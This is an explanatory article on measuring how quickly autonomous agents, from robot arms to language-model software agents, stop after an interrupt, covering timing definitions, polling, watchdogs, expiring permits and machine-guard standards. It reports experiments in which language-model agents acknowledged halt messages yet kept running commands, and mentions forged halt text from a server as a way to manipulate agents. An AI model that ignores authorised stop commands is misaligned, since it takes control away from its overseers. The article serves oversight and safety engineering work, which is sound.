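# How fast an autonomous agent stops: measuring response time to interrupts as a safety property

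## What counts as stopping, and which time is measured

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task through a long series of actions, most of them without a person approving each one. A robot that welds car bodies is an agent, and so is a program that pays a company's invoices. An *interrupt* is a command from outside the agent to stop, pause or change what it is doing. The people who run agents keep some way to send one, such as a red button on the wall, an on-screen Stop button or a monitoring program.

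No agent responds to an interrupt instantly. The command has to reach it, some mechanism has to act on the command, and anything the agent has already started will run to completion unless someone stops it. Harm can continue during this delay even if the agent obeys fully, so response time is a safety property separate from whether the agent obeys. Measuring it requires choosing when the stop begins and ends. There are several plausible choices for each, and two careful people can time the same stop and get results that differ by a factor of several hundred.

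The word "interruptibility" also has more than one meaning. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a person's readiness to let a robot disturb them, whereas in writing on AI safety it means that people can stop the machine.

### The loop an interrupt has to break

Agents of both kinds work in a feedback loop. They observe, decide, act, and then observe the result. One pass through the loop is a *step*. For example, a robot arm that lifts parts from a conveyor into a tray reads its joint angles, compares them with the planned path, adjusts the current to its motors, and reads the angles again. It often repeats this several hundred times a second.

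A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can only write text. To make a software agent from one, a developer surrounds it with a program called a harness. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, identifies the actions requested in the reply, performs them and reports the results in its next request, until the task is finished. The harness performs these actions through *tools*, which are functions that, for example, read a file or submit a payment. Here, a step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) expresses the same cycle in formal rules, under which a tool's output reaches the model only at the next request. A stop message addressed to the model must also wait for that request, but a stop that acts on the harness does not have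 to.

The length of the wait depends on how long a step takes. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and 30 calls to two public web services that stood in for tools. The median was 4.23 seconds for the model calls and 0.97 seconds for the web services. Together, these make a step of roughly five seconds, though the paper also found shorter waits in deployed agents. The robot arm runs its loop at least a thousand times in five seconds.

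### Who may interrupt, and what they may ask for

An *authorised interrupt* comes from a person or monitor entitled to give it, and the receiving side has verified this. In Joshi's design, messages that the person types carry a mark of their origin, while web pages, project files and text from other agents count only as data, so a web page containing the words "stop all work" is not an interrupt. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, want "trusted and authorised overseers" to be able to stop agents, and they expect some of these overseers will have to be automated systems that react faster than people can.

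It is not always obvious who is entitled to stop an agent. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested notices that come from the server an agent is working on rather than from the agent's owner. One notice told automated visitors to leave. When the agent's own instructions claimed that the owner had approved the work, OpenAI's GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. Munirathinam calls GPT-4o's choice arguably the correct one. The numbers are tiny, but they show why evaluators have to decide who has the authority to stop an agent before they measure its response time, since the record looks the same whether the agent rightly ignored a stranger or wrongly ignored its operator.

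There are three kinds of interrupt. A *stop* ends the task. A *pause* holds the task, with its progress intact, until someone decides whether it may continue. A *switch* replaces or amends the instructions while the agent keeps working.

A pause must hold back every action it covers until the human decides, and resuming must not repeat anything already done. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks (libraries from which developers assemble harnesses) using small scripted workflows without a language model. Five of the six offer a gate that pauses for human approval before a sensitive action. In all five, the pause held only the branch that had asked for approval, and a parallel action in the same step went ahead while the human was still deciding. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the five, LangGraph, and found that the pause took effect only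 at the boundary between steps. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did.

How quickly an agent switches to a new instruction depends on when the harness delivers it. Joshi lists three ways a harness can handle a message sent mid-task: hold it until the task ends, insert it at the next step, or reject it and make the person resend it. The first is simple to build but can be very slow. Joshi's harness allows about 100 steps per task, so at five seconds a step, a correction could wait more than eight minutes while the agent keeps following the old instructions.

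### Six moments

Six moments are enough to describe most stops.

| Moment | Robot arm | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| t0: unwanted behaviour begins | The arm leaves its planned path | The agent pays its first fraudulent invoice |
| t1: someone or something detects it | A sensor registers the deviation | A monitor raises an alarm |
| t2: the interrupt is issued | An operator hits the button | A bookkeeper presses Stop |
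| t3: the stop mechanism receives it | The signal reaches the safety controller | The command reaches the harness |
| t4: the last action under the old instructions starts | The last motor command for the old path goes out | The last payment request goes out |
| t5: the safe state is reached | The arm stands braked, its load secure | No payment is pending and none can start |

The quantities that matter are differences between these moments:

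- detection delay = t1 − t0
- decision delay = t2 − t1
- cessation latency = t4 − t2
- safe-state latency = t5 − t2
- total exposure = t5 − t0

Total exposure is the sum of the detection delay, the decision delay and the safe-state latency. The cessation latency is divided at t3 into the time the command takes to reach the agent and the time the agent continues to act after the command arrives. These two delays are separate faults with different remedies.

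Cessation latency ends at the *start* of the last action because that is the last time the agent does anything new under the old instructions. Anything later counts as a consequence. If no new action starts after t2, the cessation latency is zero, even if earlier actions or their effects continue. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual key for interrupting a program, while his harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command finished its work and the process ended only after about 30 seconds. By the definitions above, the cessation latency was zero and the safe-state latency was up to half a minute.

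The *safe state* is a condition in which neither the agent nor anything it started can exceed agreed limits. It is named in advance to prevent people from declaring afterward that wherever the system came to rest was safe. For software, Khan uses the term *commit point* for the point after which a tool can no longer take its action back, such as when the mail system has accepted an e-mail or a request has captured a payment. The agent has not reached the safe state while any action is still on its way to that point. Harm may already have occurred by the time the agent reaches the safe state, but the agent will add no more.

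Even t2 is ambiguous for a spoken command, because the command takes time to say. In research on voice assistants, *DuplexAct* (2026) defines *yield latency* as the time from the start of the user's interruption to the end of the turn the model was speaking. It measures *recovery latency* from the end of the interruption until the model resumes the conversation, so the value can be negative if the model starts too early. Either starting point is acceptable as long as it is stated with the figure.

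### One stop, three stop times

Suppose the invoice agent pays one €500 invoice per step, and a fraudster has put a batch of fake invoices in its inbox. Time zero is when the bookkeeper presses Stop. The first fraudulent payment went out at about −60 seconds, and the monitor raised its alarm at −20 seconds. The harness receives the command at 0.1 seconds, and the window shows "Stopping" at 0.2 seconds.

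This harness passes the stop to the model as a message, but the model is already composing a reply. That reply arrives at 2.8 seconds and contains a request for another payment, which takes about a second. The harness includes the stop message in its next request to the model, which takes 4.2 seconds to reply that it will stop after finishing the current invoice. The last payment request goes out at 8 seconds. The earlier payments went through immediately, but the bank queues this one for a routine check. Nobody recalls it, and it clears at 90 seconds.

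The designer of the window reports a stop time of 0.2 seconds, an engineer who reads the action log reports 8 seconds, and the company's treasurer, watching the bank account, reports 90. All three times are accurate, but they measure different events. The designer measured an acknowledgement, which proves only that the command arrived. The engineer measured the cessation latency, and the treasurer measured the safe-state latency. Khan's tests suggest that a gap between reported and actual stopping is common in practice. In each of the six frameworks, under at least one ordinary configuration, a run appeared as cancelled to the calling program, but a tool that was already running took effect afterwards.

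For the same episode, the detection delay is 40 seconds, the decision delay 20 seconds and the total exposure 150 seconds. At one payment every 5.2 seconds, eight fraudulent payments went out before the alarm, four between the alarm and the Stop key, and two after it. A harness that stopped immediately at t3 would have saved €1,000 of the €7,000. A monitor that raised the alarm 30 seconds sooner would have saved about three times as much, even if the bookkeeper reacted no faster. The treasurer could also have recalled the queued payment at 30 seconds, which would have moved t5 from 90 seconds to 30 and kept €500 in the account without any change to the agent.

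### Switch latency and overrun

When the interrupt is a new instruction, the relevant measure is *switch latency*, the time from when the instruction is issued to when the agent starts following it and continues to do so. An agent that stops promptly, takes one correct step and then returns to the old task does not meet this definition.

*Full-duplex* voice models listen while they speak, so a user can talk over them. One benchmark for such models, described in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026), measures the two halves of a switch separately: the time until the model stops speaking and the time until it begins its next response. On that benchmark, the model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) stopped and answered sooner than two rival systems but responded to the interruption less often than either. A quick response may also fail to address the interruption, and *EchoChain* (2026)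 criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing when a model yields but not whether its reasoning afterwards takes the interruption into account.

For agents that act, counting switch latency in actions can be more convenient than measuring it in seconds. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 165 tasks on websites and interrupted them, by default 60 percent of the way through, to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. They then counted the actions each agent took to meet the updated goal. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, succeeded within 10 actions in about half the tasks and within 30 actions in about 55 percent. These counts overstate switch latency because they include the actions needed to finish the task after the agent has changed course. Failures are also ambiguous,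 because an agent may take in the new requirement but fail to navigate the website.

For comparison, Zou and colleagues also scored agents that never received the message against the updated goal. When the message corrected a mistake, these agents almost never succeeded, so success by an agent that did receive it is good evidence that the agent switched goals. When the message only withdrew a detail, the agents that never received it did much better, so success is much weaker evidence of a switch.

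*Overrun* is what the agent does after the interrupt is issued, counted in whatever unit suits the harm: actions, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), distance or money. Unlike latency in seconds, it reflects how fast the agent was working. The invoice agent's overrun was two actions and €1,000. For a robot arm, the natural unit is distance. If an arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second and its brakes engage 0.2 seconds after the command, it travels 10 centimetres before it begins to slow. If it then decelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels another 5 centimetres and comes to rest 0.4 seconds after the command, with a total overrun of 15 centimetres.

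### Refusals, groups and false stops

Some agents do not stop at all. Munirathinam had agents check the health of a server, a job of a few commands, and delivered a halt after the first or second command. He recorded separately whether the agent issued no further commands, whether it mentioned the halt, and how many more commands it ran. When the halt arrived as a message in the conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned it in all 20 of their combined trials and stopped in none. They ran about 2.5 further commands on average, and the runs ended because the job was finished. The overrun would presumably have been larger on a longer job.

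When an agent ignores a halt, the latency should be recorded as "longer than the time observed", because the agent had not stopped when observation ended. Leaving the entry blank would be a serious mistake, because the average would then omit the refusals. In a later experiment Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, stopped in 16 trials out of 20, where "stopped" meant that it issued no further command. The average overrun across those 16 trials is zero by definition, and it leaves out the four trials in which the agent ignored the halt. If nothing else would ever have stopped the agent, the latency has no upper bound. A set of runs with even one unbounded latency has no mean, though it still has a median as long as more than half the runs stop. Most of the models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may comply more often, but their refusals will need to be recorded the same way.

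When several agents share a task, the group has stopped only when its last member has, so its latency is the maximum of the members' latencies, not their average. This makes long delays more common in larger groups. If each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of taking more than ten seconds to stop, a group of 10 exceeds ten seconds in almost 10 percent of stops, and a group of 100 in about 63 percent. It is also not always clear which agents belong to the group. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping an agent must be combined with reliable tracking of every sub-process it has started or delegated to other agents. An untracked sub-process never receives the interrupt, so its latency is unbounded, like that of an agent that refuses to stop.

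Checking who sent the command also takes time. That time adds to the decision delay if the check happens before the command is sent, as when a bookkeeper needs a colleague's countersignature. It adds to the cessation latency if the harness verifies the sender on receipt, which takes milliseconds with a digital signature and minutes if somebody has to telephone.

The check protects against false stops. Munirathinam built a component into the harness that ended the loop as soon as a particular halt text appeared in a tool's output. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials with the halt text, as its design guaranteed, and in none of 60 trials with ordinary output. But none of those 60 trials included an attempt to fool it. Any server can print the halt text, and Munirathinam concedes that a malicious one could use it to manipulate an agent. False stops can also happen without malice. *An LLM Is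 All You Need* includes test scenarios in which a voice model should keep talking because the sound it hears is a listener's murmur of assent, a side conversation or background speech. In these scenarios, a later stop earns a better score. Stop latency alone would favor a model that went quiet at every noise, even though such a model would be useless.

How carefully an agent should check an interrupt before obeying it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The emergency button on a factory floor requires no password, because a needless halt usually does less harm than a missed one. A forged instruction to switch tasks calls for more checking, because it would put the agent to work for the forger. Tomašev and colleagues also ask for procedures that let an agent resume safely after an unwarranted interruption. Easier resumption makes false stops less harmful, so the check can be lighter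 and faster.

### Fast or slow compared with what

Whether a stopping time is short enough depends on how much harm can happen before the agent stops. If the invoice agent had been filing faulty summaries in a folder, 90 seconds would have left about 17 files to delete. If the fault had been a program that doubled its number of copies every ten seconds, one copy would have become 512 in the same time. The robot arm stops in 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough if the nearest hand is half a metre away but too slow if it is 10 centimetres away.

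The claim to be tested is that a latency is safe or unsafe only relative to how fast harm grows. The alternative is a fixed limit, which is attractive because anyone can check it. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) uses one, passing a voice model only if it stops speaking within two seconds of the interruption. That may suit a conversation, but the robot arm at full speed would travel a metre in that time. If the claim is right, each system needs its own *time budget*, the longest time from the onset of a fault to the safe state that still prevents the harm in question, and we should compare that budget with the total exposure, not the cessation latency alone.

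Two kinds of case challenge the claim. In the first, the harm is complete before anyone could respond. When an approval gate leaked in Khan's tests, the unapproved action finished within the same step that had raised the pause, before control returned to anyone who could have rejected it. He concludes that "no human reaction time, however fast, closes" the gap. Faster responses don't help in such cases, so the protection has to come before the action. In the second, the stop itself changes how fast harm grows. A robot arm that loses power while holding a heavy part over someone's feet may drop the part. A slower stop that keeps the arm under control until it has set the part down would do less harm than an instant one.

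## Where the delay arises between the command and the last action

Five delays can separate t2, when someone issues the interrupt, from t4, when the last action under the old instructions starts:

- *transmission*: the command travels to the machine that runs the agent
- *queueing*: the command waits there behind other messages or jobs
- *checking*: the loop carries on until it next looks for interrupts
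- *blocking*: the loop has found the command but must first finish an operation that it cannot break off, as when a program has debited one account and still has to credit another
- *actuation*: the device that carries out the stop takes time to work, as when a relay needs 10 milliseconds to open and a controller that sends 500 motor commands a second gets five more through

The worst case is the sum of their largest values:

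cessation latency ≤ transmission + queueing + checking + blocking + actuation

This sum usually overestimates the total delay, because the five delays seldom all peak in the same stop. But the total delay won't exceed it if each term is right, whereas a sum of averages is little help in predicting the slow stops.

Makers of industrial safety controllers publish response times that add up the delay at each stage. ABB's *Safety function response time*, part of a controller manual, covers the stages from a signal at the input, such as an emergency button, to the reaction at the output. In one example, the input module takes 14.5 milliseconds, transport to the controller 10, the controller's logic 6, transport to the output module 10 and the output module 8. ABB adds another 10 in case one component fails during the transfer, for a total of 58.5 milliseconds. Its examples range from 56.5 to 135.5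 milliseconds. In the slowest, an analog input module has a fixed internal delay of 67.5 milliseconds, about half the total. Replacing that module would shorten the response more than any change to the controller or the network.

Some actuation happens after t4. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe communication*, which covers motor drives, counts the time a brake takes to engage as part of a drive's response to a lost connection. That time is part of the safe-state latency.

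The invoice agent's 8-second delay can also be divided into 0.1 seconds for transmission, 3.7 for checking and 4.2 for the model's reply. The reply adds delay only in designs that rely on the model to stop. The worst case for this design is about 9.5 seconds, when the command arrives just after a request has gone out. If the harness checked for a stop command immediately before each payment, no payment could start more than 0.1 seconds after the bookkeeper pressed the key, however long the model took to reply.

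### Polling and preemption

A loop that *polls* checks for a command only at set points. With *preemption*, the command interrupts whatever is running, which removes most of the checking delay but not the delay from blocking.

The default scheduler in ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots, collects the waiting jobs at a *polling point* and runs all of them, in order of priority, before it looks for new ones (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*). It never interrupts a job that has started. Even an urgent stop command that arrives just after a polling point therefore waits for the whole batch to finish. If the batch holds four jobs of 10 milliseconds and one of 60, the wait is 100 milliseconds.

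A newer scheduler, added to ROS 2 in 2023, takes one job at a time. With small modifications by Teper and colleagues, an urgent job waits for at most one lower-priority job, so the worst wait in the same example falls to 60 milliseconds. Full preemption would suspend even the 60-millisecond job to let the urgent one run.

Some software agents allow preemption too. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, can cancel a running task in the middle of a model's reply or a tool run and leave the conversation in a consistent state. It relies on a Python feature that delivers the cancellation only where the task is waiting for something, such as an answer from the network, so a long calculation that never waits delays the cancellation. Khan found that cancelling a task does not always stop a tool already running in a separate worker thread.

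Developers have a reason to keep polling despite the delay, because it lets the program stop between steps, when it is clear which work is finished. A command that interrupts at an arbitrary moment may leave a file half written. A design that combines polling and interrupts can limit both problems, but one slow polling stage can delay the whole chain. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search for solutions to a problem, a manager program checks for new results every 5 seconds and then interrupts the agent with the same signal that Ctrl-C sends. If a stop request had to wait for the manager's next check, the wait would average 2.5 seconds, however fast the signal was.

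### Why the mean wait is longer than half a step

The 2.5-second average holds because the manager checks at regular intervals. When a loop checks only between steps and the steps vary in length, the average wait is more than half the average step. Long steps take up more of the time, so a command issued at a random moment is more likely to fall in one. *STAT253/317 Winter 2019 Lecture 18* (Huang, 2019) illustrates this with buses. Passengers wait 5 minutes on average if a bus comes exactly every 10 minutes, but longer if the gaps vary and still average 10 minutes.

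The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose an agent runs n steps with lengths X₁, X₂, … Xₙ, which add up to a total time T. A command issued at a random moment falls in step i with probability Xᵢ/T. Once there, it waits on average for half the step, Xᵢ/2. Multiplying the two and adding over all the steps gives

mean wait = (X₁² + X₂² + … + Xₙ²) / (2T)

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into

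mean wait = E[X²] / (2E[X])

where E[X] is the mean step length and E[X²] is the mean of the squared lengths.

Suppose 95 percent of an agent's steps last 2 seconds and 5 percent last 60 seconds. The mean step is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.9 seconds, and the mean of the squared step lengths is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 183.8. The mean wait is the mean square divided by twice the mean step, 183.8 / 9.8, or about 18.8 seconds. This is longer than half the mean step, 2.45 seconds, because the 60-second steps fill 61 percent of the running time.

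*The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) splits the same formula into half the mean interval plus the variance divided by twice the mean. Here the two parts are 2.45 and about 16.3 seconds, so irregularity causes most of the wait. An engineer who wants faster stops should therefore start with the longest steps:

| Design | Mean time between checks | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 s | 18.8 s | 60 s |
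| Short steps cut from 2 s to 1 s | 3.95 s | 22.9 s | 60 s |
| Extra checks every 10 s within the long steps | 3.92 s | 3.4 s | 10 s |

Speeding up the short steps makes the mean wait longer, because the agent then spends a larger share of its time in long steps. Adding checks within the long steps cuts the mean wait by four-fifths without making the agent work faster. Both changes produce almost the same mean time between checks, so that average is a poor predictor of how quickly an agent stops.

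The formula assumes the command arrives at a random moment. A person who presses Stop after seeing the agent launch the wrong script does so at the start of a long step and may wait nearly the full 60 seconds. If the script starts no new action in that time, the wait counts toward the safe-state latency.

### From nanoseconds to seconds

The fastest form of preemption is a processor interrupt, an electrical signal that makes the processor leave its current program and run a short routine. Horst, Wiesböck and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Latency and Possible Throughput of External Interrupts on Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured the time from the signal to the start of the routine on ARMv8-A processors, a design common in cars. On a board with four processor cores, they triggered an interrupt every 5 milliseconds and recorded the times to within 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).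 They tested two sets of software, one that included FreeRTOS, a small operating system for time-critical work, and one that ran directly on the hardware.

Their seven test cases strained different parts of the process:

| Test case | Condition |
|---|---|
| T1 | One core, one interrupt enabled, caches (small, fast memories) off |
| T2 | As T1, with the caches on |
| T3 | As T1, but the routine empties the caches each time |
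| T4 | Up to 181 interrupts enabled |
| T5 | 15 interrupts enabled, each with its own priority |
| T6 | Two to four cores handle the same interrupt at once |
| T7 | All four cores write to random places in memory |

They built three benchmark functions from these. T2 alone gives the shortest latency. T4 with 36 additional interrupts, combined with T6, gives the longest. T2 combined with T6 on two cores gives the highest throughput, the number of interrupts the processor can handle per second.

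The shortest latency averaged 232 nanoseconds, with a few outliers. Horst and colleagues plot the longest latencies but give no figure for them. In some tests the latency varied less with FreeRTOS than without an operating system, even though FreeRTOS adds software. The researchers suspect an effect deep in the hardware but did not establish the cause, so such delays are worth measuring even when the design looks simple. The tests leave out some blocking because the interrupt always had the highest priority and the core had little else to do.

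A language model can take several seconds to respond. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, had four models direct a humanoid robot in text-only trials with made-up sensor readings. The median time to deal with one command was 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three cloud models, depending on the model and how much of the conversation it received, and 1.26 to 1.81 seconds for a small model on a local machine. One rule forbade the robot to move after its camera disconnected. Bajrami and colleagues allowed 500 milliseconds for this rule to take effect, to leave time for the round trip to the cloud, but none of the models could respond that quickly.

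The last column below shows how far a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels during each delay.

| Delay | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Processor interrupt, shortest benchmark (Horst and colleagues) | 232 nanoseconds | about 0.0001 mm |
| Safety controller, input to output (ABB) | 56.5–135.5 milliseconds | 3–7 cm |
| Call to a public web service, median (*Held While Waiting*) | 0.97 seconds | 49 cm |
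| Local model, median (Bajrami and colleagues) | 1.26–1.81 seconds | 63–91 cm |
| Cloud models, median (Bajrami and colleagues) | 3.7–5.9 seconds | 1.9–3 m |

The models in these trials are not the newest, but even a model a thousand times faster would take thousands of times longer to respond than the processor interrupt. Once a stop command has to pass through a model, improving the processor makes no noticeable difference. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple monitors on the robot should enforce the time-critical rules.

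A model's response time can also grow during a session. In an earlier run with Claude Haiku 4.5, Bajrami and colleagues sent the model the full conversation each time without *caching*, which would have let the provider reuse work on text it had already processed. Response time rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85 seconds in late ones. A stopping time measured at the start of a session may therefore be much shorter than the stopping time at the end.

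### Watchdogs and heartbeats

The loop may never reach its next check. In one of Bajrami and colleagues' early runs, the camera disconnected while a person stood near the robot, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the robot's stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn. The robot no longer responded to its operator. The researchers then limited each turn to 20 tool calls, and the limit took effect in 21 later turns. Without such a limit, a step can be arbitrarily long, so the worst-case sum is infinite.

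A *watchdog timer* sets a limit from outside the loop. It counts down, often in separate hardware, and forces a stop if it reaches zero before the program resets it, as happens when the program freezes. The reset belongs at the point where the loop checks for interrupts. If every tool call reset the timer, Gemini's runaway loop would have kept it from ever reaching zero. The timer must also allow for ordinary slow steps. To avoid needless stops, ABB recommends setting its watchdogs about 30 percent above the longest time observed in operation.

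A *heartbeat* is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delivery times. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the server marks the agent as unreachable after 25 seconds. It then notifies observers, but they may be unable to stop the agent, because it may be working normally behind a broken connection that a stop command would also have to use.

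### Permits that expire

An expiring permit solves this problem. The agent may act only while it holds a valid permit. Each permit lasts V seconds, and a supervisor renews it by replying to the agent's heartbeats. To stop the agent, the supervisor stops replying. No stop message has to arrive, so a network failure cannot keep the agent running.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. They argued that with leases, crashes and lost messages would affect performance but not correctness, and that short leases would keep the effect small.

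If the supervisor grants the last renewal no later than t2, the agent's permit to act expires no later than t2 + V, provided the agent counts the V seconds from when it sent the heartbeat that prompted the renewal. The agent sent that heartbeat before the supervisor granted the renewal, so network delays only use up part of the permit's duration. Counting from when the renewal arrives would be unsafe, because a renewal delayed in the network for a minute would extend the permit by a minute.

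Two further terms complete the bound. The agent's clock may run slow, so that V seconds on it last V + e seconds in reality. And if the software that enforces the permit checks it every c seconds, rather than before each action, the agent may continue for up to c seconds after expiry. If the longest action takes A seconds, then

last action starts no later than t2 + V + e + c

last action ends no later than t2 + V + e + c + A

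A designer can remove A from the second line by refusing any action that might outlast the permit, provided the designer knows in advance how long each action can take. The bound also assumes no pause between the check and the action. If the operating system suspends the agent then, the action goes out when the agent resumes, even if the permit has expired. It is therefore safer if the receiving system, such as a bank, also rejects expired permits.

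In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, Metere (2026) describes his company's permit system for agents that run jobs on supercomputers. In his overhead tests, permits last 10 seconds, with a heartbeat every second. A supervising program beside each process checks the permit every 100 milliseconds and suspends the process if the permit has expired. An error of 100 parts per million in an ordinary quartz clock adds only a millisecond, so the last action starts within about 10.1 seconds of the last renewal. If actions can take 3 seconds, the last one ends within about 13.1 seconds. Metere also subtracts a safety margin from the permit's duration, V, so that the permit expires on the agent's side first.

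A small experiment in *Nexus* (2026) supports the timing. Each record of where a device could be reached had a 5-second lease. The records that a program renewed every 2 seconds stayed valid throughout the 12-second trials, while the others disappeared between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. No agent was acting on these records, so the experiment tested whether they expired on time but not whether an agent would stop. Metere tested stopping with 16 agents, and all of them paused when the supervising computers, which he calls coordinators, could no longer agree. But everything ran on one machine, so the test doesn't show how the system performs on a real network.

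### What expiring permits cost

The agent cannot distinguish a supervisor withdrawing permission from an unplugged cable. It has to stop in both cases, so network failures cause false stops.

The number of false stops depends on how many heartbeats fit within the permit's life. With one heartbeat a second and a 10-second permit, the agent stops only after nine heartbeats in a row fail. If the network loses each heartbeat with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, this happens about once every 35 years. With a 2.5-second permit, two failures in a row stop the agent, which happens about 32 times an hour. The independence assumption is optimistic, because real networks often fail for a minute at a time, and an outage that long stops every agent under either setting.

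Designers of industrial controllers face the same choice. In the formula in Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2*, each lost packet the designer chooses to tolerate adds one data period to the worst-case response time on the input side and another on the output side.

The supervisor can fail as well. In Metere's system, several coordinators must agree before renewing a permit. Losing one coordinator pauses every agent if there are two or three, but not if there are four. Metere reports a false stop in one of his own runs, when the system added a third coordinator before its software was ready and could not renew any permits until that software started. Such a stop does limited harm because the system resumes the suspended processes when their permits return, but resuming them later would not be enough for a machine that is dangerous when it halts.

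A supervisor can send a stop command and stop renewing the permit at the same time. The agent then stops when the command arrives, and the permit matters only if the command is lost. Suppose the invoice agent's harness checked a 10-second permit before each payment. If the bookkeeper's Stop command never arrived, at most two more payments would go out, rather than one every 5.2 seconds until the inbox was empty. A 2.5-second permit would lower that maximum to one payment and save €500, but on the unreliable network described above it would also halt the company's payments 32 times an hour.

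## How short the stopping time must be

Whether the shorter permit is worth the extra halts depends on how much the company can afford to lose. Suppose it can absorb €3,000. The invoice agent pays €500 every 5.2 seconds, so its seventh fraudulent payment would break that limit about 31 seconds after the first. The monitor took 40 seconds to raise its alarm, so the company would exceed its limit with either permit, and even with an instant stop. It should improve the monitor first.

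Engineers in older industries make the same calculation. They identify the possible harm, work out how much time they have before it occurs, and choose a stopping method that works within that time.

### Guards on machines

A *light curtain* is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine such as a press. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops. The curtain has to stand far enough away that the movement ends before the hand arrives, and the international standard ISO 13855 gives a formula for the distance. In the 2010 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces, it is

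S = K·T + C

S is the smallest allowed distance in millimetres and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the curtain senses the hand until the dangerous movement ends. C is how far the hand can get past the curtain before the curtain senses it. For a curtain that can detect objects d millimetres wide, with d no more than 40, C is 8 × (d − 14), or zero if that is negative.

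T corresponds to the time from t1 to t5. The decision delay is close to zero because the curtain triggers the stop itself. C accounts for the detection delay as a distance.

Take a curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres and a T of 0.2 seconds. C is 8 × 16 = 128 millimetres. The designer begins with a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres a second:

S = 2,000 × 0.2 + 128 = 528 mm

When the result exceeds 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate using 1,600 millimetres a second, which gives 448 millimetres. But the standard sets a minimum of 500 millimetres for this second calculation, so the curtain must stand at least that far away.

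A designer who already knows the distance can solve for the stopping time:

T ≤ (S − C) / K

If the workshop has room for only 400 millimetres, the machine must stop within 136 milliseconds. At 500 millimetres it may take 232.5 milliseconds, because the lower speed then applies. In one of the standard's examples, a machine that stops in 250 milliseconds, with a curtain that reacts in 30 milliseconds, needs 576 millimetres.

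T is close to a worst case. An annex to the standard recommends at least ten measurements, with the stop signal given at the point in the machine's cycle that produces the longest stop. The designer uses the highest value or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is greater. A machine that averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20 therefore counts as taking at least 260, and its curtain moves back to 544 millimetres. If the machine's stopping time were more consistent, the curtain could be closer even with the same average.

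The machine can still be moving at the end of T. Another annex lets designers treat the last 2 millimetres of a crushing movement as harmless, except where the machine could crush someone's head. A machine within those 2 millimetres is in a safe state in the sense used here, because the designers define that state beforehand by what can still hurt someone.

The formula's speeds cover walking and reaching but not running, jumping or falling, and its body measurements come from people aged 14 and over. Where children may be present, the designer has to keep the higher speed and add at least 75 millimetres, which increases the curtain's distance in the first example from 500 to 603 millimetres.

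A new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), changed several of these terms. T now ends when the machine achieves "the intended risk reduction", and it typically includes allowances for measurement error and friction. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = K·T + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C, and Z adds distance for problems such as weakening brakes. The two speeds and the 500-millimetre rule remain, but the additions can increase the distance a curtain needs, so the 500-millimetre answer above holds only for the 2010 edition.

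The 2024 edition also covers machines that move toward people. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1 metre a second, its controls take 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 10 centimetres before braking and 25 while braking, and stops 0.6 seconds after sensing a person. In that time, the person may have walked 96 centimetres toward it. The robot therefore has to sense people at least 1.31 metres away, before any of the additions.

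### Time limits for cars and chemical plants

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes it as the limit within which a car's safety mechanisms must both detect a dangerous fault and react to it. *FTTI* (2024), an introductory blog post, adds that the interval is defined for the case where no safety mechanism acts, and gives 500 milliseconds as an example for a car that accelerates by itself.

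For example, if a stationary car's motor suddenly drives it forward at 3 metres per second squared, the car moves 37.5 centimetres in 500 milliseconds and 1.5 metres in a full second. The interval is 500 milliseconds if a pedestrian could be standing 37.5 centimetres ahead, or one second if nobody could be closer than 1.5 metres. The same fault in the same car can give either figure, so someone has to decide which situations are realistic. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record the time of a fault definitively but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

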